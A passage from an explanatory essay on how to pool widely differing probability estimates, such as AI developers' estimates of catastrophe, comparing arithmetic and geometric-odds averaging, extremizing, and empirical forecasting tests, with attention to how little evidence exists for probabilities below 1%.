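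Real developers would probably share some evidence and keep some to themselves. Tammet and colleagues simulated this with two sources that each saw one shared observation and one of their own. They multiplied each source's log odds by the same factor and added the results. A factor of 0.5 gives the geometric mean of odds, and a factor of 1 gives the product of the odds. The best factor was 0.6, but it still lost 0.044 bits per round. No single factor can be right for every round, because the right correction depends on what the observations showed in that round.

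### Rules between the two averages

An organiser who can't choose between the averages might use a compromise between them. One way is to raise each probability to a power r, average the results, and take the r-th root. With r = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean of the probabilities. The organiser does the same for the probabilities of no catastrophe, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 100%. For 0.1% and 10%, r = ½ gives 3.09%.

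Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, proved that whenever r is between 0 and 1, the pooled forecast's log score is at least as good as the average of the individual log scores, whatever happens. Outside that range it can be worse. They state the result for probability densities, which describe continuous quantities, but the proof also works for a yes-or-no event as long as nobody says 0% or 100%. It has two steps:

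- Because of the way logarithms curve, the logarithm of such a mean is never below the average of the logarithms.
- Before rescaling, the means for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" add up to at most 100%, so rescaling can't lower either of them.

Setting r = ½ gives a pooled estimate of 3.09%, which scores better than the two developers' average score whether or not there is a catastrophe. It scores 3.48 against their 4.61 if there is one, and 0.031 against their 0.053 if there isn't (using natural logarithms, lower is better). Other values of r can score worse than the developers' average. Setting r = −1 gives 0.21%, which scores 6.17 if there is a catastrophe, and setting r = 2 gives 6.92%, which scores 0.072 if there isn't.

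This is a good reason to avoid powers outside the range, but it doesn't help in choosing a power within the range. For this pair, any forecast from 1.00% to 5.18% does at least as well as the developers' average under both outcomes, and that interval includes both disputed answers.

A compromise with a clearer meaning is to assign probabilities to the possible explanations for the reports. Suppose that, after seeing the reports, the organiser thinks they are equally likely to form a mixture or to rest on independent evidence and a prior of 1%. The first explanation implies 5.05% and the second 1.09%, so the answer is their average, 3.07%. If the organiser adds a third explanation, independent evidence and a prior of 0.1%, which implies 10%, and gives all three equal chances, the answer rises to 5.38%. This is higher than both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds, so someone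 looking only for a compromise between those two rules could miss it. The weights are a matter of judgement, but other people can see and dispute them.

### Keeping all the estimates

Ord argued that reducing the estimates to one number too early loses information that later calculations need. Suppose two developers estimate the risk of each of ten successive steps, one at 0.1% and the other at 10%, and exactly one of them is right, with equal probability. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the ten steps is 1% if the first is right and 65% if the second is, so the overall risk is 33%. An organiser who had kept only the arithmetic mean, 5.05%, and applied it to every step would get 40%, and one who had kept only the geometric mean of odds would get 10%.

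With the full set of estimates, the organiser can also revise the risk after seeing how the steps turn out, which the pooled number alone does not allow. If all ten steps go well, the chance that the developer who estimated 10% was right falls from 50% to 26%, and the risk of the next step falls from 5.05% to 2.7%.

Sevilla answered that the spread of the estimates indicates how much new information could change your mind, and that if you can't get more information, a decision needs only one number. That seems right for a single irreversible step. The organiser should keep the full set of estimates for later steps and treat a wide spread as a reason to find out more before acting, but applying a threshold still requires a single number.

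### What developers would have to disclose

Tammet and colleagues recommend asking what the numbers represent and how the sources are related before combining reports. Once the developers have agreed on which event they are estimating, an organiser would need to know each developer's prior and evidence, and how much its estimate already reflects the others' views.

The prior is the estimate the developer would have given before seeing any results for this system, and ideally the developer should write it down at that stage. Developers can have different priors. Dividing a developer's current odds by its prior odds gives the likelihood ratio of its evidence, which the organiser can apply to their own prior. Suppose one developer moved from 1% to 0.1% and another from 5% to 10%. The first cut its odds about tenfold and the second roughly doubled them. If their evidence is independent and the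 organiser began at 2%, the combined probability is 0.43%.

The organiser needs a source for their own prior, such as the pooled estimate for an earlier step or a panel of good forecasters with no special knowledge of the system. If neither developer's estimate has changed since before the tests, the developers have no new evidence to combine and are just reporting different priors.

A developer could report only a likelihood ratio and keep its test results secret, but the organiser also needs to know which findings overlap. Suppose two developers began at 1% and both now say 9.2%. The pooled probability is 9.2% if they saw the same warning sign, but 50% if they saw independent warning signs of equal strength.

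With three or more developers, knowing how much each pair has in common isn't enough. Tammet and colleagues show this with three chains of reasoning that support the same conclusion. The first and second chains share one premise, the second and third share another, and every premise has an 85% chance of being true. The probability that at least one chain holds is 89.8%. Combining the chains two at a time gives 83.2%, because the calculation drops the information about which premises the first two used. Developers would therefore have to list their findings one by one.

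The organiser also has to know whether the developers have talked to each other. If the two developers who began at 1% and saw separate warning signs tell each other what they saw and update correctly, both will report 50%. Either average will then give 50%, which is the right answer. An organiser who didn't know they had talked and treated their reports as independent would count each warning twice and arrive at 99%.

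In theory, talking should remove the disagreement. Neyman describes Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who share a prior must have equal estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Scott Aaronson later showed that people who share a prior can get close to agreement quickly just by telling each other their latest estimates in turn. So if two developers have exchanged estimates several times and still say 0.1% and 10%, they probably began with different priors, or at least one of them doubts the other's honesty or reasoning. If their priors differ, the formula for a shared prior doesn't apply, and the organiser would have to ask each developer for its prior.

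## Which rule has forecast better?

The theoretical arguments all depend on where the estimates came from, which an organiser usually doesn't know. A more direct test is to pool old forecasts on questions whose answers are now known and see which rule came closer. In most such tests, the geometric mean of odds has beaten the arithmetic mean by a small margin. Much of that margin seems to come from forecasters being underconfident and to have little to do with odds.

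### Two ways to score a forecast

These comparisons use the Brier score (the squared error) and the log score, and lower is better on both. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
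| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

Suppose 2 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gave each event 1% gets an average Brier score of 0.0197, and one who gave each 0.1% gets almost the same score, 0.0200. Their average log scores differ more, at 0.102 and 0.139. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the log score for an event that happens rises by 2.30 with each tenfold cut in its forecast probability.

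Scores are only comparable on the same set of questions, because some sets are easier than others.

### Tests with human forecasters

David Seaver ran an early comparison in 1978, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions. The two rules did about equally well. However, the individual estimates lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules seldom differ much, so the experiment was unlikely to show that either rule was better.

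Advocates of the geometric mean of odds most often cite *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which pooled forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median on the Brier score, but lost to some more elaborate rules. The best rule averaged the log odds and multiplied the result by a factor above 1, a step called extremizing, which moves the pooled probability further from 50%. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, an online summary of the study, the best factor was between 1.161 and 3.921, and the researchers fitted it to the same data they used for scoring.

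Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 rules on up to three sets of questions. The first set was about whether 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, discussed each finding at a workshop before giving their final estimates. The other two sets came from a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. For one of these, which had 304 events, Hanea and colleagues drew random groups of ten forecasts.

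The arithmetic mean was among the worst rules on at least two of four measures in every set. But the geometric mean of odds wasn't the best rule either, and on the replication questions it was mediocre on every measure except calibration, which Hanea and colleagues consider the least reliable. An extremized arithmetic mean did best most consistently. The differences were small. Brier scores ran from 0.11 to 0.15 on the replication questions, from 0.09 to 0.10 on one tournament set and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the other. Hanea and colleagues warn that such gaps are "hardly enough to justify strong orderings".

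The winning rule also changes the average drastically. With the setting Hanea and colleagues used for the replication questions, it turns an average of 30% into 6.2% and an average of 10% into 0.01%. They chose that setting because it gave the best results on those questions. They note that extremizing helps only when the average is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was for more than 84% of their questions.

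These studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because Satopää and colleagues' forecasts and Hanea and colleagues' 304 events both come from the Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament. Its forecasters answered questions about politics and economics, most of which resolved within a year.

### The Metaculus comparison

The largest separate test uses forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public questions and revise their forecasts. In 2021 one of Sevilla's readers, who posts as Simon M, took 847 resolved yes-or-no questions and pooled the forecasts on each in several ways. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Simon M tested each rule twice, with equal weights and with Metaculus's own weights, which favour people who updated recently.

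| Rule | Brier, recent forecasts favoured | Log, recent forecasts favoured | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |

The geometric mean of odds has the best score in every column. For scale, a forecaster who knows only that 36% of Metaculus questions resolve "yes" and answers 36% every time gets a Brier score of 0.230 on a slightly larger set of 899 questions. Pooling the crowd's forecasts with the arithmetic mean, weighted towards recent ones, lowers that score by 0.108, and switching to the geometric mean of odds lowers it by another 0.006. In log terms, the switch raises the typical probability given to the true outcome from 67.6% to 69.1%.

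On the latest 330 questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.090 and a log score of 0.290, compared with 0.094 and 0.310 for the arithmetic mean. The difference in Brier scores had narrowed from 0.006 to 0.004, but the difference in log scores had hardly changed. The median scored almost the same as the geometric mean of odds, at 0.091 and 0.294.

The geometric mean of the raw probabilities did even better at first, scoring 0.114 and 0.368, although it gives inconsistent answers for an event and its opposite. Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that interesting things would happen, and this rule pulls every forecast down. It did much worse when Sevilla swapped "yes" and "no" on every question, and it was no longer ahead when he later repeated the original test. A rule can evidently score best by correcting the bias of one particular group of forecasters, and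 the geometric mean of odds may have done well for the same reason.

### Why groups of forecasters can be underconfident

Underconfidence matters most here. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* how a group's average forecast can be too close to 50% even when its members are well calibrated.

Their first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by up to 90, so the average drifts towards 50%. The same effect appeared in the earlier example, where tenfold errors in both directions turned a true 1% into an average of 4.6%. The geometric mean of odds avoids this problem, and the median largely does too.

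The second reason affects all three rules. People who know they have seen only part of the evidence give cautious estimates, which is sensible for each of them but makes the pooled estimate too cautious. Suppose five people start at 50%, each sees a separate piece of evidence, and each arrives at 60%. Together their evidence justifies 88%, but every average of their estimates is still 60%.

Baron and colleagues correct for both effects with one formula:

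extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as multiplying the log odds by a. With a = 2.5, it turns 70% into 89%. Tammet and colleagues point out that extremizing the geometric mean of two forecasts by a factor of 2 is the same as multiplying their odds, which connects two rules from the previous section. Choosing the factor therefore means guessing how much of the forecasters' evidence is separate. If both forecasters have exaggerated, the right factor is lower, and it falls below 1 if they have more than doubled their log odds. The organiser should then move the pooled forecast *towards* 50%. Baron and colleagues found some groups whose forecasts needed this.

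To estimate the size of the correction in practice, they took 80 two-option questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project and grouped the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise. They then looked for the factor that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters and rule | Best factor | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, arithmetic mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
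| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, arithmetic mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits the explanation. The experts' forecasts needed less correction, presumably because the experts felt they were missing less information, and the median needed less than the mean because only the second effect applies to it. But in both groups, the arithmetic mean did worse than the median before extremizing and better afterwards. Ranking the rules without extremizing may therefore show only which one happens to be closest to the right level of confidence.

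Baron and colleagues didn't include the geometric mean of odds in this table, though they mention that averaging log odds "seems to do slightly better" than averaging probabilities when both are extremized. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a study of geopolitical tournament forecasts by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods also reduce bias and make better use of what the forecasters know.

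Extremizing usually improves a forecast's score a little but sometimes worsens it a lot. With a factor of 2.5, a pooled forecast of 10% becomes 0.41%. If the event doesn't happen, the log score improves by 0.10, and if it does, the score worsens by 3.19. Extremizing therefore improves the average score only if events that the group puts at 10% happen less than about 3% of the time. Simon M tried this factor on the 847 Metaculus questions, favouring recent forecasts. The Brier score of the geometric mean of odds improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but its log score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386.

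### Mennen's objection

Mennen suggested that the geometric mean of odds did better in these studies because it nearly always gives a more extreme answer than the arithmetic mean. Any rule that gave more extreme answers would have scored better if the forecasters were underconfident. Mennen therefore expected extremizing each average by its own best factor to remove the advantage.

Sevilla ran that test on Metaculus data, trying every factor from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05. The Brier scores came out equal, and the geometric mean of odds had the better log score. These are Sevilla's later figures for 899 questions, again favouring recent forecasts:

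| Rule | Factor | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | None | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds | None | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized | 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |

Extremizing both rules cuts the gap between their Brier scores from 0.006 to 0.001 and the gap between their log scores from 0.022 to 0.005. Mennen was therefore mostly right, since more than three quarters of the advantage came from more confident forecasts. The extremized arithmetic mean also beats the plain geometric mean of odds on both scores. Sevilla interpreted the remaining difference in log score as a sign that averaging log odds helps when some forecasts are extreme. That is plausible, but the difference is small, and Sevilla gave no margin of error for it.

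Sevilla also chose both extremizing factors using the same questions that the test then scored. This makes both extremized rules look better by about the same amount, so it has little effect on the comparison between them, but it exaggerates how much an organiser would gain from extremizing. Simon M pointed out that unless a group is perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve its past forecasts. In a fairer test, Simon M extremized each forecast by the factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from the plain geometric mean of odds and from the median.

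One likely reason is that the Metaculus crowd had changed. By the site's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards. Simon M also argued that there is less reason to extremize when forecasters can see each other's numbers, because their forecasts then share more information. The same would apply to developers who exchange evidence before giving estimates.

### Extremizing away from what?

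The usual extremizing formula moves forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense if forecasters with no information would say 50%, but nobody starts at 50% on whether a training run will end in catastrophe. Suppose two developers both began at 0.1%, and separate warning signs have raised each of them to 1%. Their combined evidence justifies about 9%. Extremizing their shared 1% by a factor of 2 gives 0.01%, because the formula treats 1% as strong evidence of safety even though both developers have become more worried.

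Neyman and Roughgarden instead move the pooled forecast away from the prior. Sevilla tried this on the 899 questions with their factor, which is about 1.73 for a large group. Moving the geometric mean of odds away from 50% by this factor gave scores of 0.111 and 0.351. Moving it away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", improved the scores to 0.106 and 0.340, the best of any method Sevilla tried.

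The 36% also came from hindsight, although the share had been fairly stable over the years. Using the 36% improved the log score by 0.011, about twice the difference between the two extremized averages. Metaculus has hundreds of resolved questions from which to estimate such a starting point, but an organiser pooling catastrophe estimates has none.

### Weights mattered more than the rule

In Simon M's first table, the choice of weights matters more than the choice of rule. Starting from the equally weighted arithmetic mean, favouring recent forecasts improves the Brier score by 0.016, to 0.122, while switching to the geometric mean of odds with equal weights improves it by only 0.008, to 0.130.

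A panel of developers would get little of that gain, because recency weights help on Metaculus when some forecasts are months old, and the developers would all submit their estimates at about the same time. Simon M found that weighting people by the quality of their forecasts helped even more than weighting by recency. Metaculus's own forecast scored 0.110 and 0.359 on the 722 questions where it was available, though it did less well on later ones. Developers have no track record on catastrophes, but an organiser could score them on questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a new model will pass a test of dangerous capabilities.

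Hanea and colleagues looked for signs of a good forecaster that don't require a track record. They asked people for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, and some of their rules gave more weight to people with narrow ranges. On the replication questions, four of the five rules with the best Brier scores used the width of the range. Weighting people by the number of reasons they gave did relatively badly by the same measure. Hanea and colleagues treat these results as suggestive because they cover only 25 findings. A narrow range could also be a poor sign of accuracy in an AI developer's forecast, since a developer that wants to proceed has a motive to sound certain.

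### Crowds of AI forecasters

Most of the recent comparisons pool forecasts from language models instead of people. Much of this work uses ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute that collects questions about future events and scores forecasts as the events resolve. Its creators pooled nine forecasts per question, from three models given three prompts each. They compared the median with two geometric rules but did not test the arithmetic mean, so their results can't show whether it forecasts better than the geometric rules.

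In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used ForecastBench to test whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They compared 70 model configurations in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. They tried both a linear pool and a log-odds pool, with a weight for each model learned from earlier data. With the learned linear pool, a weighted variant of the arithmetic mean, a pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups and came within 5% of its Brier score in all of them. Learning the weights mattered, but adding more models didn't consistently help.

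Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds, the harmonic mean and the median with two methods that learn from past results. Fifteen language models gave probabilities for questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The main test used only the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, because the models' training data might have included the answers to older ones. Both learned methods had lower Brier scores than any single model or any of the fixed rules. A simple weighted formula did about as well as a neural network, so the benefit seems to come from the weights. Douven trained both methods on 160 earlier questions with known answers, which is not possible for AI catastrophe.

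For repeated forecasts from a single system, the choice of rule may hardly matter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives Brier scores of 0.1140 for the arithmetic mean of ten forecasts and 0.1138 for the median. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts made no meaningful difference either. Ten runs of one system probably share most of their information and, unlike AI developers, have no rival interests.

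*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two averages for such repeated runs. On the Brier score, the arithmetic mean always does at least as well as the runs do on average, but the geometric mean of odds can do worse. For example, if two runs forecast 0.1% and 10% and the catastrophe happens, their average Brier score is 0.904. The arithmetic mean scores 0.902, and the geometric mean of odds scores 0.979.

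The geometric mean of odds does better when a run fails and the system records 50% by default. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails, the arithmetic mean drops by 9 percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by only about 4. The same problem arises when a person answers 50% to mean "no idea". If four developers answer 1% and a fifth answers 50% for that reason, the arithmetic mean is 10.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.5%.

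The older ranking has therefore not become a general rule. For human forecasters, no newer comparison as large as the Metaculus one seems to have overturned it. The plain geometric mean of odds remains a reasonable default for a large crowd that tends to be underconfident. For AI forecasters, the clearest gains come from weights learned on past questions, and Peng and colleagues' main result uses a linear pool.

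## Do those results hold for probabilities below 1%?

Nobody seems to have checked. The comparisons that favour the geometric mean of odds use data with almost no forecasts below 1%, mostly because the forecasters could not enter them. Yet the pooling rules differ most when some estimates are that small and others are much larger, which is the situation anyone pooling estimates of AI catastrophe faces.

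### The smallest forecast each dataset could hold

Seaver's *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978) used questions with two possible answers, so someone who knew nothing should say 50%, and no individual estimate fell below 5%. Sevilla later simulated groups of ten forecasters. When individual estimates ran from 10% to 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds typically differed by at most 3 percentage points. When the estimates ran from 0.7% to 99.2%, the gap could reach 18 points.

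The IARPA tournament, which supplied most of the academic evidence, had a different limit. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years, in which 2,365 people forecast 166 political events. Participants entered probabilities to two decimal places, so somebody who believed 0.1% had to enter either 0 or 1%. They also knew that the organisers would grade them by Brier score. For a forecaster who believed 0.1%, entering 1% added only 0.00008 to the expected penalty and entering 0 added 0.000001, so participants had little reason to think hard about the difference.

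A single entry of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, so a researcher testing that method has to replace zeros with some small number, and the choice of number can decide the result. If four people say 5% and a fifth enters zero, the pooled probability is 3.6% if the researcher replaces the zero with 1%, but 1.5% if the replacement is 0.01%. The 69-question study of geopolitical forecasts drew on the same project, so it probably has the same problem.

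Simon M's Metaculus comparison, the largest test of the two rules, doesn't cover forecasts below 1%, so it leaves out the cases in which the rules disagree most. The published code takes the crowd's forecasts on a grid of 99 values, from 1% to 99%, so a forecaster who believed 0.1% would appear as 1% or higher. If that forecaster appeared as 1% and a second as 10%, the arithmetic mean would be 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds 3.2%, a ratio of 1.7. With the true beliefs of 0.1% and 10%, the ratio would be 4.8.

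Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, came closer to testing small probabilities by allowing individual forecasts as low as 0.01% and using the log score, which distinguishes between small forecasts. In simulations with ten experts, pooling log odds with fitted weights clearly beat averaging when the experts' errors were independent, but averaging did about as well once the errors had a correlation of 0.5. However, the simulated events happened half the time, and typical forecasts were around 27% or 73%, so hardly any would have been near 0.01%. Kahn's real data were medical records on diabetes and liver disorders. The liver set has 345 records, so an outcome with a true frequency of 0.1% would have a 71% chance of not appearing in it.

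Neyman and Roughgarden cite the 69-question study and Sevilla's 2021 essay to support their claim that logarithmic pooling does very well on real-world data. One of Sevilla's readers suggested repeating the Metaculus comparison on only the questions where forecasts were widely spread. That would have been the right test, at least for probabilities down to 1%, but nobody seems to have published it.

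### How many questions a test would need

The log score makes it possible to work out how large such a test would have to be. Suppose an event of some kind happens with true frequency q, and one forecast says q while a rival says r. On average, the correct forecast's log score is better by

D = q × ln(q/r) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))

per question. The first term covers the questions where the event happens, and the second covers the rest. Log scores add up across independent questions, and the difference between two totals is the logarithm of how strongly the outcomes favour one forecast over the other. To favour the correct forecast by 20 to 1, the total must therefore reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which on average takes 3.0/D questions.

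| True frequency | Rival forecast | D | Questions needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.05% | 1.04% | 0.0404 | About 75 | About 4 |
| 1.04% | 5.05% | 0.0244 | About 120 | About 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0041 | About 740 | About 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0024 | About 1,250 | About 1 |

To compare two forecasts, a test mainly needs enough questions for a few of the events to happen. When both forecasts are a tenth as large, it needs ten times as many questions. Telling a probability of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 10,000 would take at least 7,400 questions.

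These are averages, and a single test can easily give weaker evidence. If the rules give 5.05% and 1.04% on each of 75 questions, seeing four events favours 5.05% by 29 to 1, and seeing three favours it by about 6 to 1. Two events are almost neutral, and no events favours 1.04% by 22 to 1. If the true frequency is 5.05%, the chance of four or more events is only about 53%.

A test that is too small also tends to favour the rule that gives the lower number. If events of some kind happen 0.5% of the time, a set of 100 questions has a 61% chance of containing no event. A forecast of 0.1% will then score better than the accurate forecast of 0.5%. An error in favour of the higher number is rarer but larger, because one event outweighs many questions without one. For the original pair, a single catastrophe would favour the arithmetic mean by 4.8 to 1, and it would take 38 questions without one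 to cancel that.

A forecasting platform could collect seventy-five questions within a few years if it let people enter probabilities as low as 0.1% and chose questions on which their forecasts differed by a factor of a hundred. The questions would need to be independent, since ten questions about the same election provide little more evidence than one. Even a clean result would describe only the forecasters who took part. Their low forecasts might be based on better or worse information than a developer's low estimate, and the right pooling rule depends on which is true.

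### Why Brier scores hardly separate small forecasts

Under the Brier score, the correct forecast's average advantage is the squared difference between the two forecasts, (q − r)². That is 0.0016 for forecasts of 5.05% and 1.04%, but 0.000016 for forecasts of 0.5% and 0.1%, which is too small to show in a table that gives scores to three decimal places.

The squared difference depends only on the distance in percentage points, so the Brier score penalizes forecasting 1.04% when the true probability is 5.05% about as much as forecasting 46% when it is 50%. The log score penalizes the first error about twelve times as much as the second.

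This matters most when a test mixes rare events with ordinary questions, as most do, because a rule could then be badly wrong about every rare event and still come out ahead on both the Brier and log scores. Suppose a tenth of the Metaculus questions had been events with a true frequency of 5.05%, and the arithmetic mean had given exactly that while the geometric mean of odds had given 1.04%. The error would have worsened the geometric mean's overall Brier score by only 0.00016, compared with its overall lead of 0.006, and its log score by 0.004, compared with a lead of 0.022.

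Counting correct yes-or-no answers is an even worse way to compare pooling rules. Tammet and colleagues point out that rules can give quite different probabilities that still fall on the same side of 50%. When all the estimates are small, every rule's answer is "no", so all the rules get the same accuracy score.

### What is known about small forecasts

There is also little data on how accurate forecasts as low as 0.1% are in general, so an organiser has little basis for deciding whether to take them at face value. To be 95% confident that events given a 0.1% chance happen no more than 0.3% of the time, you would need about a thousand independent forecasts of 0.1%, with none of the events happening. No platform seems to have published such a check. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, speaking personally, called the forecasting of low probabilities "very little studied" and said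 that the institute had begun a project on it.

Some evidence suggests that people's small probability estimates carry information. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which follows research on predicting mass atrocities, reported on a study of geopolitical forecasts that compared precise probabilities with verbal phrases and coarse scales. Forcing forecasts into a few categories made them less accurate, and Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers, said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This is a reason to let developers report 0.3% instead of "very low", but it doesn't show that they can tell 0.1% from 0.01%, or how to pool their estimates.

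The format of the question can also change small answers. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, answers depended on whether people had to give probabilities or odds, and the size of the effect surprised the organisers. The same staff member thought the format mattered less for the tournament's own participants, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Developers are probably more like the experts, but asking all of them in the same format takes no extra effort.

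The Metaculus users tend to overestimate dramatic outcomes, which favours the geometric mean of odds for unlikely events because it gives the lower answer. But forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks. Actual progress fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

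If the same people also underestimated the risk from AI, pooling would need to raise their estimates. That assumption is very uncertain, because someone can be wrong about how fast a model learns mathematics and still be right that a more capable model will be safe. But the Metaculus bias is no reason to expect estimates of AI catastrophe to be too high.

### A 2.3% forecast that came true

The best evidence about small forecasts on AI comes from the same tournament that produced the widely quoted medians for AI extinction. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. One was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According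 to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

The gold medal alone shows very little. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster considers 2.3% likely should happen about once in 43 times, and someone who makes 30 independent forecasts of that size has an even chance of seeing at least one of the events happen. The tournament also had many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. The gold medal was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast (8.6%) as under the superforecasters' (2.3%), which is weaker evidence than most people would want before dismissing a group of forecasters.

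The medal shows even less about pooling. The arithmetic mean of 2.3% and 8.6% is 5.45% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.5%, so the medal favours the arithmetic mean by only 1.2 to 1.

The case against the superforecasters is stronger when the other AI results are included:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
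| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They clearly aren't, since faster progress in language models would raise all four. Somebody who misjudged that one trend would get all four wrong, so the strength of the evidence is somewhere between that of one surprise and that of four independent surprises.

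Developers who all give 0.1% because they expect progress to be gradual would share a mistake in the same way.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individuals' forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no figures for the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds, so it supports pooling but not either of those rules in particular. Individuals did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. The institute attributes this partly to the number of unlikely events in the set that didn't happen. This is the small-test problem again, because a method that always predicts that nothing will happen looks accurate until an unlikely event occurs.

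The tournament offers little support for weighting developers by their accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. Correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accurate forecasters weren't concentrated among either the worried or the unworried, so giving them more weight probably wouldn't have changed the pooled risk much. This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for judging long-run risk, especially as 38 questions measure skill only roughly.

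More forecasts will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%, so the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.1%. Even a "yes" would favour the arithmetic mean by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 to 1.

### Pooling small risks of nuclear war and extinction

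Without a direct test, we can only look at how people have pooled small probabilities in practice. Luisa Rodriguez took the arithmetic mean of four estimates of the chance of a nuclear war within a year (1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%) and got 1.10%. Sevilla used the same four estimates to illustrate the geometric mean of odds, which gives 0.84%.

Although all four estimates are small, the rules nearly agree because the highest estimate is less than six times the lowest. Nobody could settle the choice between 0.84% and 1.10% by experiment, because even if 1.10% were the true frequency, it would take about 7,800 independent questions to favour it over 0.84% by 20 to 1.

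Sevilla thought the difference probably wouldn't matter in a cost-benefit analysis, since the probability changes by less than three in a thousand. But expected harm is proportional to the probability, and 1.10% is 32% more than 0.84%. For a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people, the difference is worth noticing, though it is small compared with the uncertainty in the four estimates.

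Vasco Grilo's case is much harder. Grilo estimated extinction risks by fitting several probability distributions to the same historical data and using each one to calculate the chance of an event large enough to kill everybody. Distributions that give similar probabilities for ordinary events can give vastly different ones for extreme events. The resulting estimates spanned many orders of magnitude, and Grilo took their median.

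Five invented results show how much that choice matters. If the distributions give one in 1,000, one in 100,000, one in 10 million, one in a billion and one in 100 billion, the median and the geometric mean of odds are both one in 10 million. The arithmetic mean is about one in 5,000, or 2,000 times as high, and the highest estimate accounts for 99% of it.

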